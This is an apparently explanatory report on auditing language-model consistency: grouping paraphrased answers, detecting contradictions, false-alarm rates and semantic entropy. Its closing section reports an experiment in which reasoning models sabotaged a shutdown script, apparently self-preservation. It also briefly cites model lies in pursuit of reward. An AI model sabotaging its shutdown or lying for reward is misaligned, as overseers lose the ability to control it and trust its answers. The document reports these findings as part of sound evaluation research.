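The shortcut is valid if sameness is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. True mutual entailment is transitive, so any member can represent its whole group. But the algorithm relies on a model's judgments of entailment, which may not be transitive.

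### Why the order of the answers matters

Suppose the question is "How was Curie's health in her last years?", and a model gives these answers:

- A: "She was ill."
- B: "She was in poor health."
- C: "She was frail."

Imagine that the NLI model accepts A and B as equivalent, and also B and C, but rejects A and C. Each of these judgments is reasonable, because the wording changes a little at each step. If the algorithm represents each group by its first member, the groups depend on which answer comes first:

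| Order of the answers | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and B together, C alone |
| B, A, C | All three together |
| C, B, A | C and B together, A alone |

When B comes first, A and C both match it, so all three form one group. When A comes first, B joins it, but the algorithm then compares C only with A and starts a second group. If an auditor measures consistency as the share of answers in the largest group, the result is 100% in the first case and 67% in the second, even though the answers and judgments are the same. Independent samples have no natural order, so nothing about the model explains this difference.

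If a new answer had to match every member of a group, A and C would never be grouped together. This example would always produce two groups, but whether B joined A or C would still depend on the order. Another option is to merge all answers connected by a chain of matches. The groups then don't depend on the order, but a long chain of small changes can put answers that clearly differ in the same group.

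With about ten answers, an auditor can compare every pair. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, point out that this takes much less computing than generating the answers, because the NLI model is much smaller. The auditor can use the full set of judgments to find the chains, then group the answers several times, shuffling them each time, and report how much the result changes.

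### Numbers and dates

NLI models can make mistakes even when comparing a single pair of answers. Lamb and colleagues found that the models often fail to recognise "20" and "twenty" as the same answer, which creates too many groups. They also found that the models struggled with different date formats and often made the opposite error, treating nearby dates such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988" as equivalent.

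The error with dates is more serious for an audit because it can hide a conflict. If a tool groups "1910" with "1911", the model will seem consistent about the year of Curie's chemistry prize, and it may also seem accurate. Lamb and colleagues mark a model's answer by taking the group in which the model has the most confidence, drawing up to four answers from it at random, and counting the model as correct if any of them matches the reference. This makes the marking less sensitive to wording, but if the group mixed the two years, drawing a single "1911" would be enough for the model to be marked correct.

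They fixed this by converting numbers to digits before grouping and rewriting every date as year, month and day. Ordinary code can then compare the dates exactly, without an NLI model.

### Answers that differ in detail

In many pairs of answers, one is more specific than the other, and the two neither paraphrase nor contradict each other. Examples are "professional basketball player" and "basketball player" for what someone does for a living, and "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" for where someone was born. The two occupations seem to be the same answer, while the two birthplaces seem to be different answers, even though both pairs differ only in how specific they are.

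Under strict mutual entailment, the two answers in each pair make different claims, because the general answer doesn't entail the specific one. But the question can supply the missing detail. When the question asks for someone's occupation, "basketball player" implies the longer answer, because a person who plays basketball for a living is a professional. A question about a birthplace doesn't narrow Hawaii down to Honolulu, so those two answers still make different claims.

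Lamb and colleagues give a similar example. They treat "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" as equivalent answers to the question of whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. The second answer adds the play's title, but this doesn't change whose servant Gobbo is, and anyone who knows the play could have added it.

When one answer is more detailed than another, the two can be treated as the same claim if the extra detail doesn't narrow down the answer to the question. This depends on how precise an answer the question calls for. "7 November 1867" and "1867" are equivalent answers to "In what year was Curie born?" but not to "When exactly was Curie born?" Lamb and colleagues use the same principle when they check answers against a reference. If the reference gives only a year, they accept any date within that year.

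In the invented answers about Curie, Answer A says that she was born in Warsaw and Answer B says that she was born in Poland. Because Warsaw is in Poland, "born in Warsaw" entails "born in Poland", but not the reverse, since someone born in Poland could have been born in Kraków. If the question was "In which country was Curie born?", the auditor can merge the two claims. If it was "Where was Curie born?" or "Who was Marie Curie?", they are different but compatible.

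Huang's clustering rule in *DecMetrics* would merge them anyway, since it needs entailment in only one direction. This is useful for finding redundant claims within one answer, but risky when comparing several answers. Suppose three samples give Curie's birthplace as Poland, Warsaw and Kraków. "Warsaw" and "Kraków" each entail "Poland", so both can join its group, which then contains two answers that can't both be true. This can happen even if every entailment judgment is correct.

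Keeping the claims apart can also mislead. One model might answer "Warsaw" five times and "Poland" five times, while another answers "Warsaw" five times and "Kraków" five times. Strict grouping gives both models two groups of five, so a measure based only on group sizes would rate them equally inconsistent, although only the second model has given conflicting answers.

An auditor can avoid both problems by recording one-way entailment as a separate relation. In a truth audit, evidence that Curie was born in Warsaw then supports both claims, while evidence that she was born in Poland supports only the general one. In a consistency audit, the auditor counts the pair as a difference in detail rather than a disagreement.

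### How often the methods agree with people

McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and collected 100 responses to each from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One human annotator sorted the responses by meaning, and the researchers compared three kinds of grouping method with the annotator's judgments.

One method used an NLI model to judge entailment, and another asked GPT-4o-mini itself. The third used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The DBSCAN algorithm then grouped responses whose embeddings lay within a set distance of each other.

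The simplest measure of success is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs on which the method and the annotator agree about whether the two responses belong together. This can be misleading when there are many groups. If 100 responses fall into ten equal groups, about 91% of the pairs are different, so a useless method that gave every response its own group would still score 91%. The Fowlkes–Mallows index corrects for this by ignoring the pairs that both keep apart:

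$$\text{FMI} = \frac{T}{\sqrt{(T + F)(T + M)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of pairs that both put together, $F$ the number that only the method puts together, and $M$ the number that only the annotator does. The useless method would score 0. These are the results for questions on which the annotator found more than one meaning:

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index |
|---|---|---|
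| NLI model | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini as grader | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

McCabe and colleagues conclude that the entailment methods did best by most measures. The NLI model and the grader performed almost equally well, so there was little reason to use the larger model. But with a strict distance limit, embeddings came close on pairwise agreement and scored slightly higher on the index. They also beat the NLI model on a third measure, normalized mutual information, 0.71 to 0.64.

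With embeddings, someone has to choose the limit. At 0.15, agreement fell to 0.66, and an auditor without human labels wouldn't know that this limit was too loose. Embeddings also measure similarity, not equivalence. "Curie won in 1910" and "Curie won in 1911" are very similar but conflict. Questions like "Name a continent" don't test this weakness much, because continent names are easy to tell apart.

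Lamb and colleagues report a higher figure for the NLI method. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, and collected ten answers to each from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. An NLI model grouped the answers, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 then judged whether the answers in each group were equivalent and whether different groups had different meanings. The researchers reviewed Claude's judgments by hand and put the method's accuracy at 94%.

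Most of the errors involved refusals. The NLI model put responses that conveyed the same lack of information into separate groups, especially if they were wordy. "I don't know" and "The records are unclear" make no claim about the answer, so neither clearly entails the other. In a consistency audit, such errors would make a model that always declines to answer look inconsistent. An auditor can avoid them by putting refusals in their own category before grouping the rest. This requires checking the whole response, since one that begins "I am not sure, but" may go on to give an answer.

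Agreement is lower for open-ended responses. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed a program to recognise equivalent responses so that they could train models to give more varied ones. They used human judgments from NoveltyBench, a test of response variety, in which annotators had compared pairs of responses to 1,100 prompts. On 100 pairs held back for testing, NoveltyBench's own classifier agreed with the annotators 79% of the time, and a new classifier that could process longer texts agreed 78% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse than both, perhaps because the classifiers had been trained on the same human judgments.

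### Why 94% and 79% are not comparable

The gap between these figures doesn't show that grouping is 15 points harder for open-ended responses, because the two tests measured different things.

Li and colleagues scored single pairs, while Lamb and colleagues checked the grouping of ten answers, which form 45 pairs. If the 94% is a share of questions, as the set-up suggests, one mistake was enough to fail a question. If errors were independent, the NLI model would have to be right on about 99.9% of pairs to reach 94%. But errors aren't independent, and many pairs of short answers are easy because the wording is almost the same. In another check by Lamb and colleagues, simple text matching and the NLI model agreed 91% of the time on whether an answer matched the reference.

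The tests also used different standards of sameness. Lamb and colleagues asked whether answers had the same meaning. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and o1-mini to judge whether the second response would give the reader substantially new information. By their standard, two jokes that play on the double meaning of "bug" are equivalent, although jokes assert nothing and so can't entail each other. They also describe two recommendations of the wallet maker Bellroy as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, while an auditor who asked only which shop the model recommends would count one answer. For mathematics problems, they trained another classifier to detect different strategies, so two solutions can count as different even if they reach the same result.

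The human judgments also differed in how independent they were. NoveltyBench's annotators compared the responses directly, while Lamb and colleagues reviewed labels that Claude had assigned. People who see a suggested label may be inclined to accept it. Both samples were also small. With 100 pairs, chance could move the 79% by about eight points in either direction.

An auditor therefore can't use either figure to predict how well a tool will group claims from biographies or medical answers. To find out, the auditor can have two people independently label a few hundred pairs of claims from the audit, using a written rule for differences in detail. How often the two agree shows how clear the rule is. The auditor should then report separately how often the tool wrongly merges claims and how often it wrongly splits them, because wrong merges can hide conflicts, while wrong splits make a model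 look less consistent than it is.

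## When two claims contradict each other

Answers A and B contradict each other because they give different years, 1911 and 1910, for Curie's chemistry prize. Claims that she won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911 don't conflict, because those years belong to different prizes. Anyone auditing a model's consistency has to tell these cases apart, often for thousands of pairs of claims.

### Contradictories, contraries and mere differences

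Two claims can differ and still both be true. When claims conflict, logicians distinguish two cases. Two claims are contradictories if exactly one is true, as with "Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Curie did not win a Nobel Prize in Chemistry". They are contraries if at most one is true, as with "Curie won the prize in 1910" and "Curie won the prize in 1912", which are both false.

The number of errors an auditor can infer from a conflict depends on whether the claims are contradictories or contraries. Exactly one of two contradictory claims is false, but two contraries may both be false. If ten samples give ten different years for the chemistry prize, at least nine are wrong, and perhaps all ten. Conflicting claims about dates, names and amounts are nearly always contraries, so a consistency check usually gives only a minimum number of errors.

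Adding "not" to a sentence doesn't always produce its contradictory. "Her third Nobel Prize was for medicine" and "Her third Nobel Prize was not for medicine" both presuppose that she won at least three Nobel Prizes. Strawson thought that such sentences were neither true nor false when their presupposition was false.

### Strict and loose definitions

Under a strict definition, two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning found this too narrow for practical use in *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008). They count two sentences as contradictory if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously", which is closer to how people judge contradictions. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory under this looser definition but not under the strict one, because each could have sold the other a boat.

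The looser definition relies on what usually happens, so it can fail for unusual people. Hardly anyone has won two Nobel Prizes, so a grader who knew nothing about Curie might label "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" a contradiction, but both are true. An auditor can reduce such mistakes by asking the grader to name the fact that prevents both claims from being true.

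On either definition, two texts can contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. De Marneffe and colleagues give the example of one text about a moon of Pluto that is 25 miles across and another that gives Titan's diameter as 5,100 kilometres. The sizes conflict only if a reader mistakes one moon for the other. Texts often don't make clear whether they are about the same thing, so de Marneffe and colleagues assume that matching descriptions refer to the same person or thing unless there is clear evidence against it. If one text says that a woman stabbed her partner because she didn't want to watch Germany's final match, and another says that a woman passionately wanted to watch the game, they treat the two women as the same person.

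Assuming that two claims describe the same event is safer for rare events than for common ones. President Kennedy was assassinated once, so a text that places his murder in Texas conflicts with one that places it in Washington. But a report of five Iraqi soldiers killed on a Friday near Beiji doesn't conflict with a report of three killed on a Saturday near Adhaim, because such attacks were frequent at the time. When the researchers added a filter to remove pairs about different events, the share of their program's flagged contradictions that were correct rose from 55% to 62% on development data.

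If an auditor asks a model the same question repeatedly, the auditor can usually assume that the answers are about the same thing. This assumption is riskier when the claims come from answers to different questions. For example, "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911" and "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1935" are both true if the first is about Marie Curie and the second is about her daughter.

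De Marneffe and colleagues also count conflicting reports as contradictions. In their example, eyewitnesses said that a man called de Menezes had jumped over a turnstile at a London station, while leaked documents suggested that he had walked in casually. This definition suits someone who compares news sources, but not someone who audits a model, because an answer that describes both accounts asserts only that the accounts exist. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) treat a similar case as a false alarm, because "Alice believes Earth is flat" doesn't conflict with "Bob believes Earth is round".

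### A test to apply to each pair

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a more precise test. Their benchmark, PatternEval, looks for four faults in the answers of models that process both images and text, and one of the faults is contradiction. A grading model may report a "hard contradiction" only if it can point to two passages that meet these conditions:

- They concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
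- They refer to the same conditions and time, and use the same way of measuring.
- They cannot both be true.
- The model has not withdrawn either of them or offered it as one possibility among several.

The researchers wrote the test for passages within one answer, but most of it also works for claims from different answers.

| Pair of claims | Contradiction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 / in 1910 | Yes | She won that prize once |
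| Curie was born in Warsaw / in Poland | No | Both can be true |
| "She won it in 1910. Sorry, it was 1911." | No | The model withdrew the first claim |
| "The pope is Francis", written in 2024 / "The pope is Leo XIV", written in 2026 | No | The times differ |
| "My client is innocent" / "The defendant is guilty", written for the two sides of a mock trial | No | The model asserts neither |

The verdict on Curie's prize assumes that Answer B's "chemistry prize" is the Nobel Prize and that both answers date the prize in the same way. The second assumption matters more for other winners. Albert Einstein received the 1921 physics prize in 1922, so two answers that give different years for it may both be right. Similarly, "Curie was born in Poland" and "Curie was born in the Russian Empire" don't conflict if the first refers to today's borders and the second to those of 1867.

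A correction counts only if the model makes it explicitly. If an answer dates an event to 1910 in its first paragraph and 1911 in its last without noting the change, both claims count. One independent sample can't correct another, because the model generates each without access to the others. The exception for changed facts applies only if the facts changed between the answers, so a model that gives two different names for the current pope on the same day contradicts itself.

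Conflicting claims that a model makes in different roles still contradict each other, unless a role stops the model from asserting one of them. Suppose a user asks a model the same question twice, telling it to answer first as a chemist and then as a historian, and gets 1911 and then 1910. These answers contradict each other because readers would take both as fact.

The test sometimes disagrees with the looser definition. De Marneffe and colleagues list a contradiction between a report that an explosion in Qana killed more than 50 civilians and a finding of "28 confirmed dead thus far". Under Wang and colleagues' test, these don't conflict, because a count of confirmed deaths can be incomplete. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates conversations with planted faults to test graders, uses an even looser standard. Its instructions for a subtle self-contradiction include changing "primary factor"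 to "one of several factors". Both descriptions can be true of the same factor, although the second suggests that no factor stands out. A detector built for one standard would appear to make many mistakes on a benchmark that uses another, so an auditor should check which standard a benchmark uses before relying on its scores.

### Why compatible answers don't form groups

An auditor can't group answers by whether they contradict each other, because compatibility isn't transitive. Suppose a model gives a politician's birthplace as "Hawaii" in eight samples, "Honolulu" in one and "Hilo" in one. "Hawaii" is compatible with both "Honolulu" and "Hilo", but those two contradict each other because the politician can't have been born in both cities.

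As with paraphrases, merging answers through chains of matches would put all ten in one group and hide the conflict. Requiring each answer to match every member of a group would make the groups depend on the order of the answers. Unrelated claims are also compatible, so the same rule would group "He was born in Honolulu" with "He studied law".

An auditor should therefore use mutual entailment to form groups, and separately count the contradictions between groups. Here, that gives three groups and one conflicting pair of answers out of 45. This describes the model better than calling it 100% consistent, or 80% consistent because eight answers have the same wording.

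### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Suppose an answer contains three claims: A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and C is taller than A. Any two can be true together, but all three can't, so a tool that compares only pairs will miss the contradiction. Totals can cause the same problem. If an answer says that a picture contains six circles, with three on the left and four on the right, the conflict appears only when someone adds up the parts.

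*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that such sets can be as large as one likes. To see the idea behind the proof, suppose five people each won one of four prizes, and a model claims of every two of them that they won different prizes. Any two of these ten claims can be true together, but all ten can't, because there are only four prizes. Any nine can also be true together, since the two people in the missing claim could have shared a prize. Checking claims in threes or fours therefore wouldn't be enough either, and the number of checks would grow quickly, since 100 claims form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 groups of three.

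*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) tests whether models notice conflicts that involve three documents. RAG systems fetch documents and give them to a model before it answers. In the paper's example, one document says that the Smiths always go to the tropics for their winter holiday, and another says that they enjoy skiing every winter. A third, meant to make the first two incompatible, says that they take only one holiday a year, always in winter.

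The documents in this example may not conflict, because the Smiths might ski near their home. Two expert annotators found a conflict in only 17 of 40 such three-document cases. Gokul and colleagues take this as evidence that the contradictions are subtle, but some may not be contradictions. In another example from their paper, the first two documents have identical text, so no third document could make them contradict each other.

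*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) provides cleaner evidence. It gave models 380 lists of contradictory spatial relations between objects in a fictional place. The models had to work out how two of the objects were related or report that the list was inconsistent. GPT-4o reported the inconsistency in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini in 91% and 99%. However, every list was inconsistent, so a model that always reported an inconsistency would have scored 100%. The models also had all the relations in one place, whereas an auditor may have to collect them from a long answer. For heights, dates and other orderings, the auditor can extract each relation and use ordinary code to search for loops.

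### The preface paradox

Even careful people sometimes make claims that can't all be true. In 1965, philosopher D. C. Makinson described an author who has good grounds for every claim in a book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains errors. If the preface is right, at least one claim in the book is false, so the preface and the book's other claims can't all be true, although each seems reasonable.

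Suppose the book contains 500 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The preface's remark that the book contains an error therefore has about a 99.3% chance of being true, slightly higher than that of any individual claim.

Some philosophers insist that rational beliefs must be consistent, and say the author should leave out the preface or present each claim as probable. But leaving out the preface would hide something the author has good reason to believe, and adding "probably" to all 500 claims would tell readers very little. Other philosophers accept that a rational person can hold an inconsistent set of beliefs if the set is large enough.

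A short calculation shows why size matters. If a set of claims can't all be true, at least one is false whatever the facts are. The expected number of false claims is therefore at least one. This number is the sum of each claim's chance of being false, so for *n* claims

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{claim } i \text{ is false}) \geq 1$$

At least one of the three claims about height must have a one in three or greater chance of being false, and a careful speaker shouldn't assert it without a hedge. For the 501 claims in the book and its preface, the average chance of being false could be as low as 0.2%. A careful speaker should therefore avoid small inconsistent sets of claims but may be unable to avoid large ones. An auditor shouldn't count a general warning such as "I can make mistakes" as contradicting the rest of an answer. Other joint inconsistencies are more serious when fewer claims are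 needed to produce them.

### Why most flagged pairs may be false alarms

Real contradictions are rare among all pairs of claims, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor extracts 100 claims and compares all 4,950 pairs. Ten pairs conflict, and the detector finds 90% of these but also flags 2% of the rest. It then flags 9 real contradictions and about 99 pairs that don't conflict.

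| | Real contradictions | Other pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared | 10 | 4,940 | 4,950 |
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |

Only 9 of the 108 flags (about 8%) are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2%. An auditor who reported all 108 contradictions without checking them would overstate the true number more than tenfold.

The problem is worse if a single flagged pair is enough to label a whole answer inconsistent. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out that the chance of at least one flag grows with the number of statements. Ten claims form 45 pairs, so at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and if the errors are independent, a consistent answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of failing. A much longer answer would almost certainly fail. The paper proposes training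 a model to judge the whole set at once, which could also detect conflicts that don't appear in any single pair.

Benchmarks often make a model's reports of contradictions look more reliable than they would be on real text, because benchmarks contain far more contradictions. In Gokul and colleagues' test, 1,167 of the 1,867 document sets contained a planted contradiction. With step-by-step prompting, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet found 57% of the contradictions, and 95% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it flagged about 5% of the sets without a contradiction. At the same rates, if only 1 in 100 sets contained a contradiction, about one flag in ten would be right.

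### Comparing only claims about the same subject

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to compare fewer pairs. Suppose the 100 claims cover 20 subjects, with five claims about each. Comparing only claims on the same subject leaves 200 pairs. If nine of the ten real contradictions are among them, the same detector would flag about 12 pairs, 8 of them correctly.

This estimate may be too optimistic, because claims about the same subject are easier to confuse. One sentence might give a company's profit growth as 32%, and another might give the growth in its US orders as 12%. De Marneffe and colleagues' program flagged a pair like this because it didn't detect that the figures measured different things. If the false-alarm rate among the 200 pairs were 10% instead of 2%, only 8 of about 27 flags would be right, which is still much better than 9 of 108.

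A tool that sorts claims by their grammatical subject misses conflicts between claims that seem to be about different subjects. In an example from de Marneffe and colleagues, one text says police defused rockets at a plant where about 100 people were working, and another says 100 people were injured. The tool would put the rockets and the injuries in different groups. It could also separate claims that use different names for the same person, and it can't detect when claims about several subjects can't all be true together.

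Semnani and colleagues used search instead of fixed subjects to find contradictions within Wikipedia. Their tool, CLAIRE, takes one fact, searches Wikipedia for related passages, and decides over several rounds whether any of them contradict it. It can also look up unfamiliar terms and details that distinguish people with similar names. Out of 700 randomly chosen facts, CLAIRE flagged 44, and a manual check confirmed 23 of those, so about half of the flags were right even though contradictions were rare.

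From this they estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia (plus or minus 1.7 points) conflict with another part of it. The true share may be higher because CLAIRE can miss conflicts. In a separate collection of 331 inconsistent facts, 55% of the conflicts involved numbers. In 42% of those, the two numbers differed by one, often in a date. The one-year gap between Answers A and B is therefore a common kind of conflict.

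Many of CLAIRE's false alarms would fail Wang and colleagues' test. The tool mixed up different people with the same name, compared facts from different periods, and treated rounded figures or translated titles as conflicts. When an extracted fact had no date, the tool sometimes failed to detect that a later fact had replaced it. Restoring the missing context before comparing claims should prevent some of these errors.

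### How accurate current detectors are

Detectors do best when two separate texts conflict directly. In Gokul and colleagues' test, the open model Llama 3.3 70B detected 89% of the contradictions between two documents, but only about a third of those within a single document. Claude 3 Sonnet was the most accurate on contradictions within a document, detecting 46%. The test used synthetic contradictions and models from 2024, so newer models may do better. Its results are only a rough guide to comparing two answers from the same model, because the model was also given other documents besides the two that conflicted.

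Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of conflicts that Claude 3 Sonnet found from 30% to 57%, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's share from 54% to 20%. An auditor who changes the grading model should therefore test the prompt again.

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a Llama 3.2 model, with several prompts, on finding contradictions within documents. The test set, ContraDoc, has 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 consistent documents. The documents average about 38 sentences, or roughly 700 pairs of sentences, so there are many chances for a false alarm. When prompted to criticise its own judgment, the Llama model missed many more of the inconsistent documents than it did with the other prompts, but raised far fewer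 false alarms.

A detector can also flag the right document for the wrong reason, so Tan and colleagues check which sentences it gives as evidence. Their method removes the sentences the model flags, asks it again about what remains, and repeats this until the model finds nothing more. A final prompt discards weak evidence. The method improved the evidence, but no prompting method was clearly best at deciding whether a document was inconsistent.

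Most of the contradictions a language model reports in real documents may be false. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), language models searched ten privacy policies for conflicts such as a promise to collect no personal information followed by a statement that the company collects email addresses. Between 9.1% and 26.3% of the reported contradictions were real, depending on the model and prompt. The specialised tools in the comparison found no valid contradictions. Nobody had a complete list of the contradictions in the policies, so the study couldn't measure how many the models missed.

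Semnani and colleagues also tested CLAIRE on Wikipedia facts they had selected as likely to be inconsistent and labelled by hand. With GPT-4o, it classified 69.3% of the test facts correctly, compared with 59% for labelling every fact "consistent". A simpler method, with one search and one judgment, reached 69.0%, so CLAIRE's extra steps added little accuracy. The extra steps may be more useful to people who check the results. In a small study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

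Detecting contradictions is still difficult for newer grading models. Wang and colleagues compared the judgments of five, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with human labels on 2,500 model answers. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found. Scores ranged from 56.1 to 62.5 for contradiction and from 90.2 to 95.3 for leaked reasoning, which often has obvious signs such as "let me check". About 54% of the contradictions the best grader flagged were real, in a collection the researchers had deliberately filled with faulty answers.

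The researchers then used that grader on 25 models, each with and without extended reasoning. On average, it flagged a contradiction in 2.74% of answers. The rate was 34.5% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model with reasoning and 0.14% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Grading errors could not plausibly explain a gap that large. But 0.14% of the 2,415 prompts is only three or four answers, so a few wrong flags could change the order of the best models.

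## Measuring consistency across repeated and reworded questions

Suppose a model dates Marie Curie's chemistry prize to 1911 in one conversation and to 1910 in another. The model may have picked a year more or less at random, or the answer may have changed because the question was worded differently or because a user insisted on 1910. To find out which, an auditor has to vary one thing at a time.

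### What to vary

| What changes | Example | What conflicting answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | The same question 20 times | The model has no settled answer |
| The wording | "When did Curie win the prize?" / "In what year did Curie receive the prize?" | The answer depends on the phrasing |
| The surrounding context | The same question after a text about another chemist | Other material can displace the answer |
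| The pressure | A user who insists on 1910, or a task that rewards a false date | The model will abandon or misstate its usual answer |

Each kind of conflict can also have an innocent explanation. Two wordings may not mean quite the same thing, and a document in the prompt may give the model a good reason to change its answer. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found that it has no agreed definition of consistency and that some definitions in use contradict each other. They also warn against sampling at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, because it can force the model into words it would not normally use and so exaggerate its inconsistency.

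*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known early test of consistency across rewordings. It studied BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. For example, a model had to complete both "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". The researchers collected 328 such patterns for 38 relations, but measured consistency only on the 31 relations with a single right answer. When a relation has several right answers, a model can give different ones and still be correct, as when it names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one sentence and Bulgaria in another.

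For each fact, the researchers compared every pair of patterns and counted how often the model chose the same answer for both. BERT-large did so for 61.1% of pairs, even though it could choose only from a list of suitable answers for each relation. Random sampling can't explain the conflicts, because the researchers used each model's top-ranked answer. BERT-large was more consistent about facts it got right under at least one wording (65.2%) than about the rest (48.1%). These models are far weaker than current ones, but later researchers have adopted the design.

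### Turning 20 answers into a number

Suppose an auditor asks a model 20 times when Curie won her chemistry prize, and groups the answers by meaning. Fourteen give 1911, four give 1910 and two give 1903. The simplest measure of consistency is the share of answers in the largest group, here 70%.

Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs in which both answers fall in the same group. Twenty answers form 190 pairs. The three groups contain 91, 6 and 1 pairs, so agreement is 98/190, or about 0.52.

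Entropy, which Huang applied to the claims within one text, can also measure how widely repeated answers are spread. Here the groups' shares of the answers give

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree, and for 20 answers it can't exceed ln 20, or about 3.0. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of positions, here about 2.2, which means the answers are as varied as if they were split evenly among 2.2 positions.

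| Split of 20 answers | Largest group | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (nats) | Effective positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 19, 1 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 14, 4, 2 | 70% | 0.52 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 14 and six single answers | 70% | 0.48 | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| 10, 10 | 50% | 0.47 | 0.69 | 2.0 |

The measures can rank models differently. A model whose answers split 14, 4 and 2 scores as more consistent on pairwise agreement than one whose answers split 10 and 10, but as less consistent on entropy, because entropy gives more weight to small groups. An auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results. Someone who will rely on the majority answer needs the share of the largest group, while someone who will ask only once may care more about pairwise agreement.

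All of these measures can miss rare answers. If a model gives a certain answer 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 samples. For an answer that comes up 1% of the time, the chance is 82%.

### Semantic entropy as an error detector

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the entropy of groups of answers to find "confabulations", their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

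Their method draws ten answers to a question, groups those that entail each other, and calculates the entropy of the groups. They weight the groups by the model's word probabilities if these are available, and otherwise by each group's share of the answers, which works about as well. High entropy is a warning that the answer may be wrong, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

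They tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, and 0.698 for asking the model how likely its answer was to be true. The models were all open, had up to 70 billion parameters, and are now several years old.

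Grouping errors can cause false warnings. One model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others. The tool put the year and the full date in different groups, so it wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

Long texts need an extra step, because a model that writes a biography twice may discuss the person's family in one version and career in the other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. They asked the original model each question three times and used the average entropy across a claim's questions as its warning score.

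Like any consistency check, semantic entropy misses an error that a model repeats every time. If a model wrongly answers "1910" twenty times, its entropy is 0, which looks better than the 0.80 for a model that usually gives the right year. Elazar and colleagues tested a simple program that always gave the most common answer for each relation, such as the same city for everyone's birthplace. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

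Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and list several causes of repeated errors, including misconceptions in the training data, systematic reasoning failures, and lies in pursuit of a reward. They still think that confabulations made up a large share of errors, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can also detect other kinds of error. Confabulations may not make up a large share of newer models' errors, so an auditor who relies on semantic entropy should first check a sample of low-entropy answers against a reference.

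### Conflicts that ambiguity and indifference can't explain

A model's answers can vary even if it isn't contradicting itself. One cause that Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) discuss in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* is ambiguity. If a question has several reasonable readings, a model may answer a different one each time. In one experiment, reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of problems. The sabotage, which looked like self-preservation, largely stopped once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems.

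The other cause is indifference. When researchers measured how often models chose to save people from one country over another, a model with no preference still had to name a country. When other researchers added a neutral option, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

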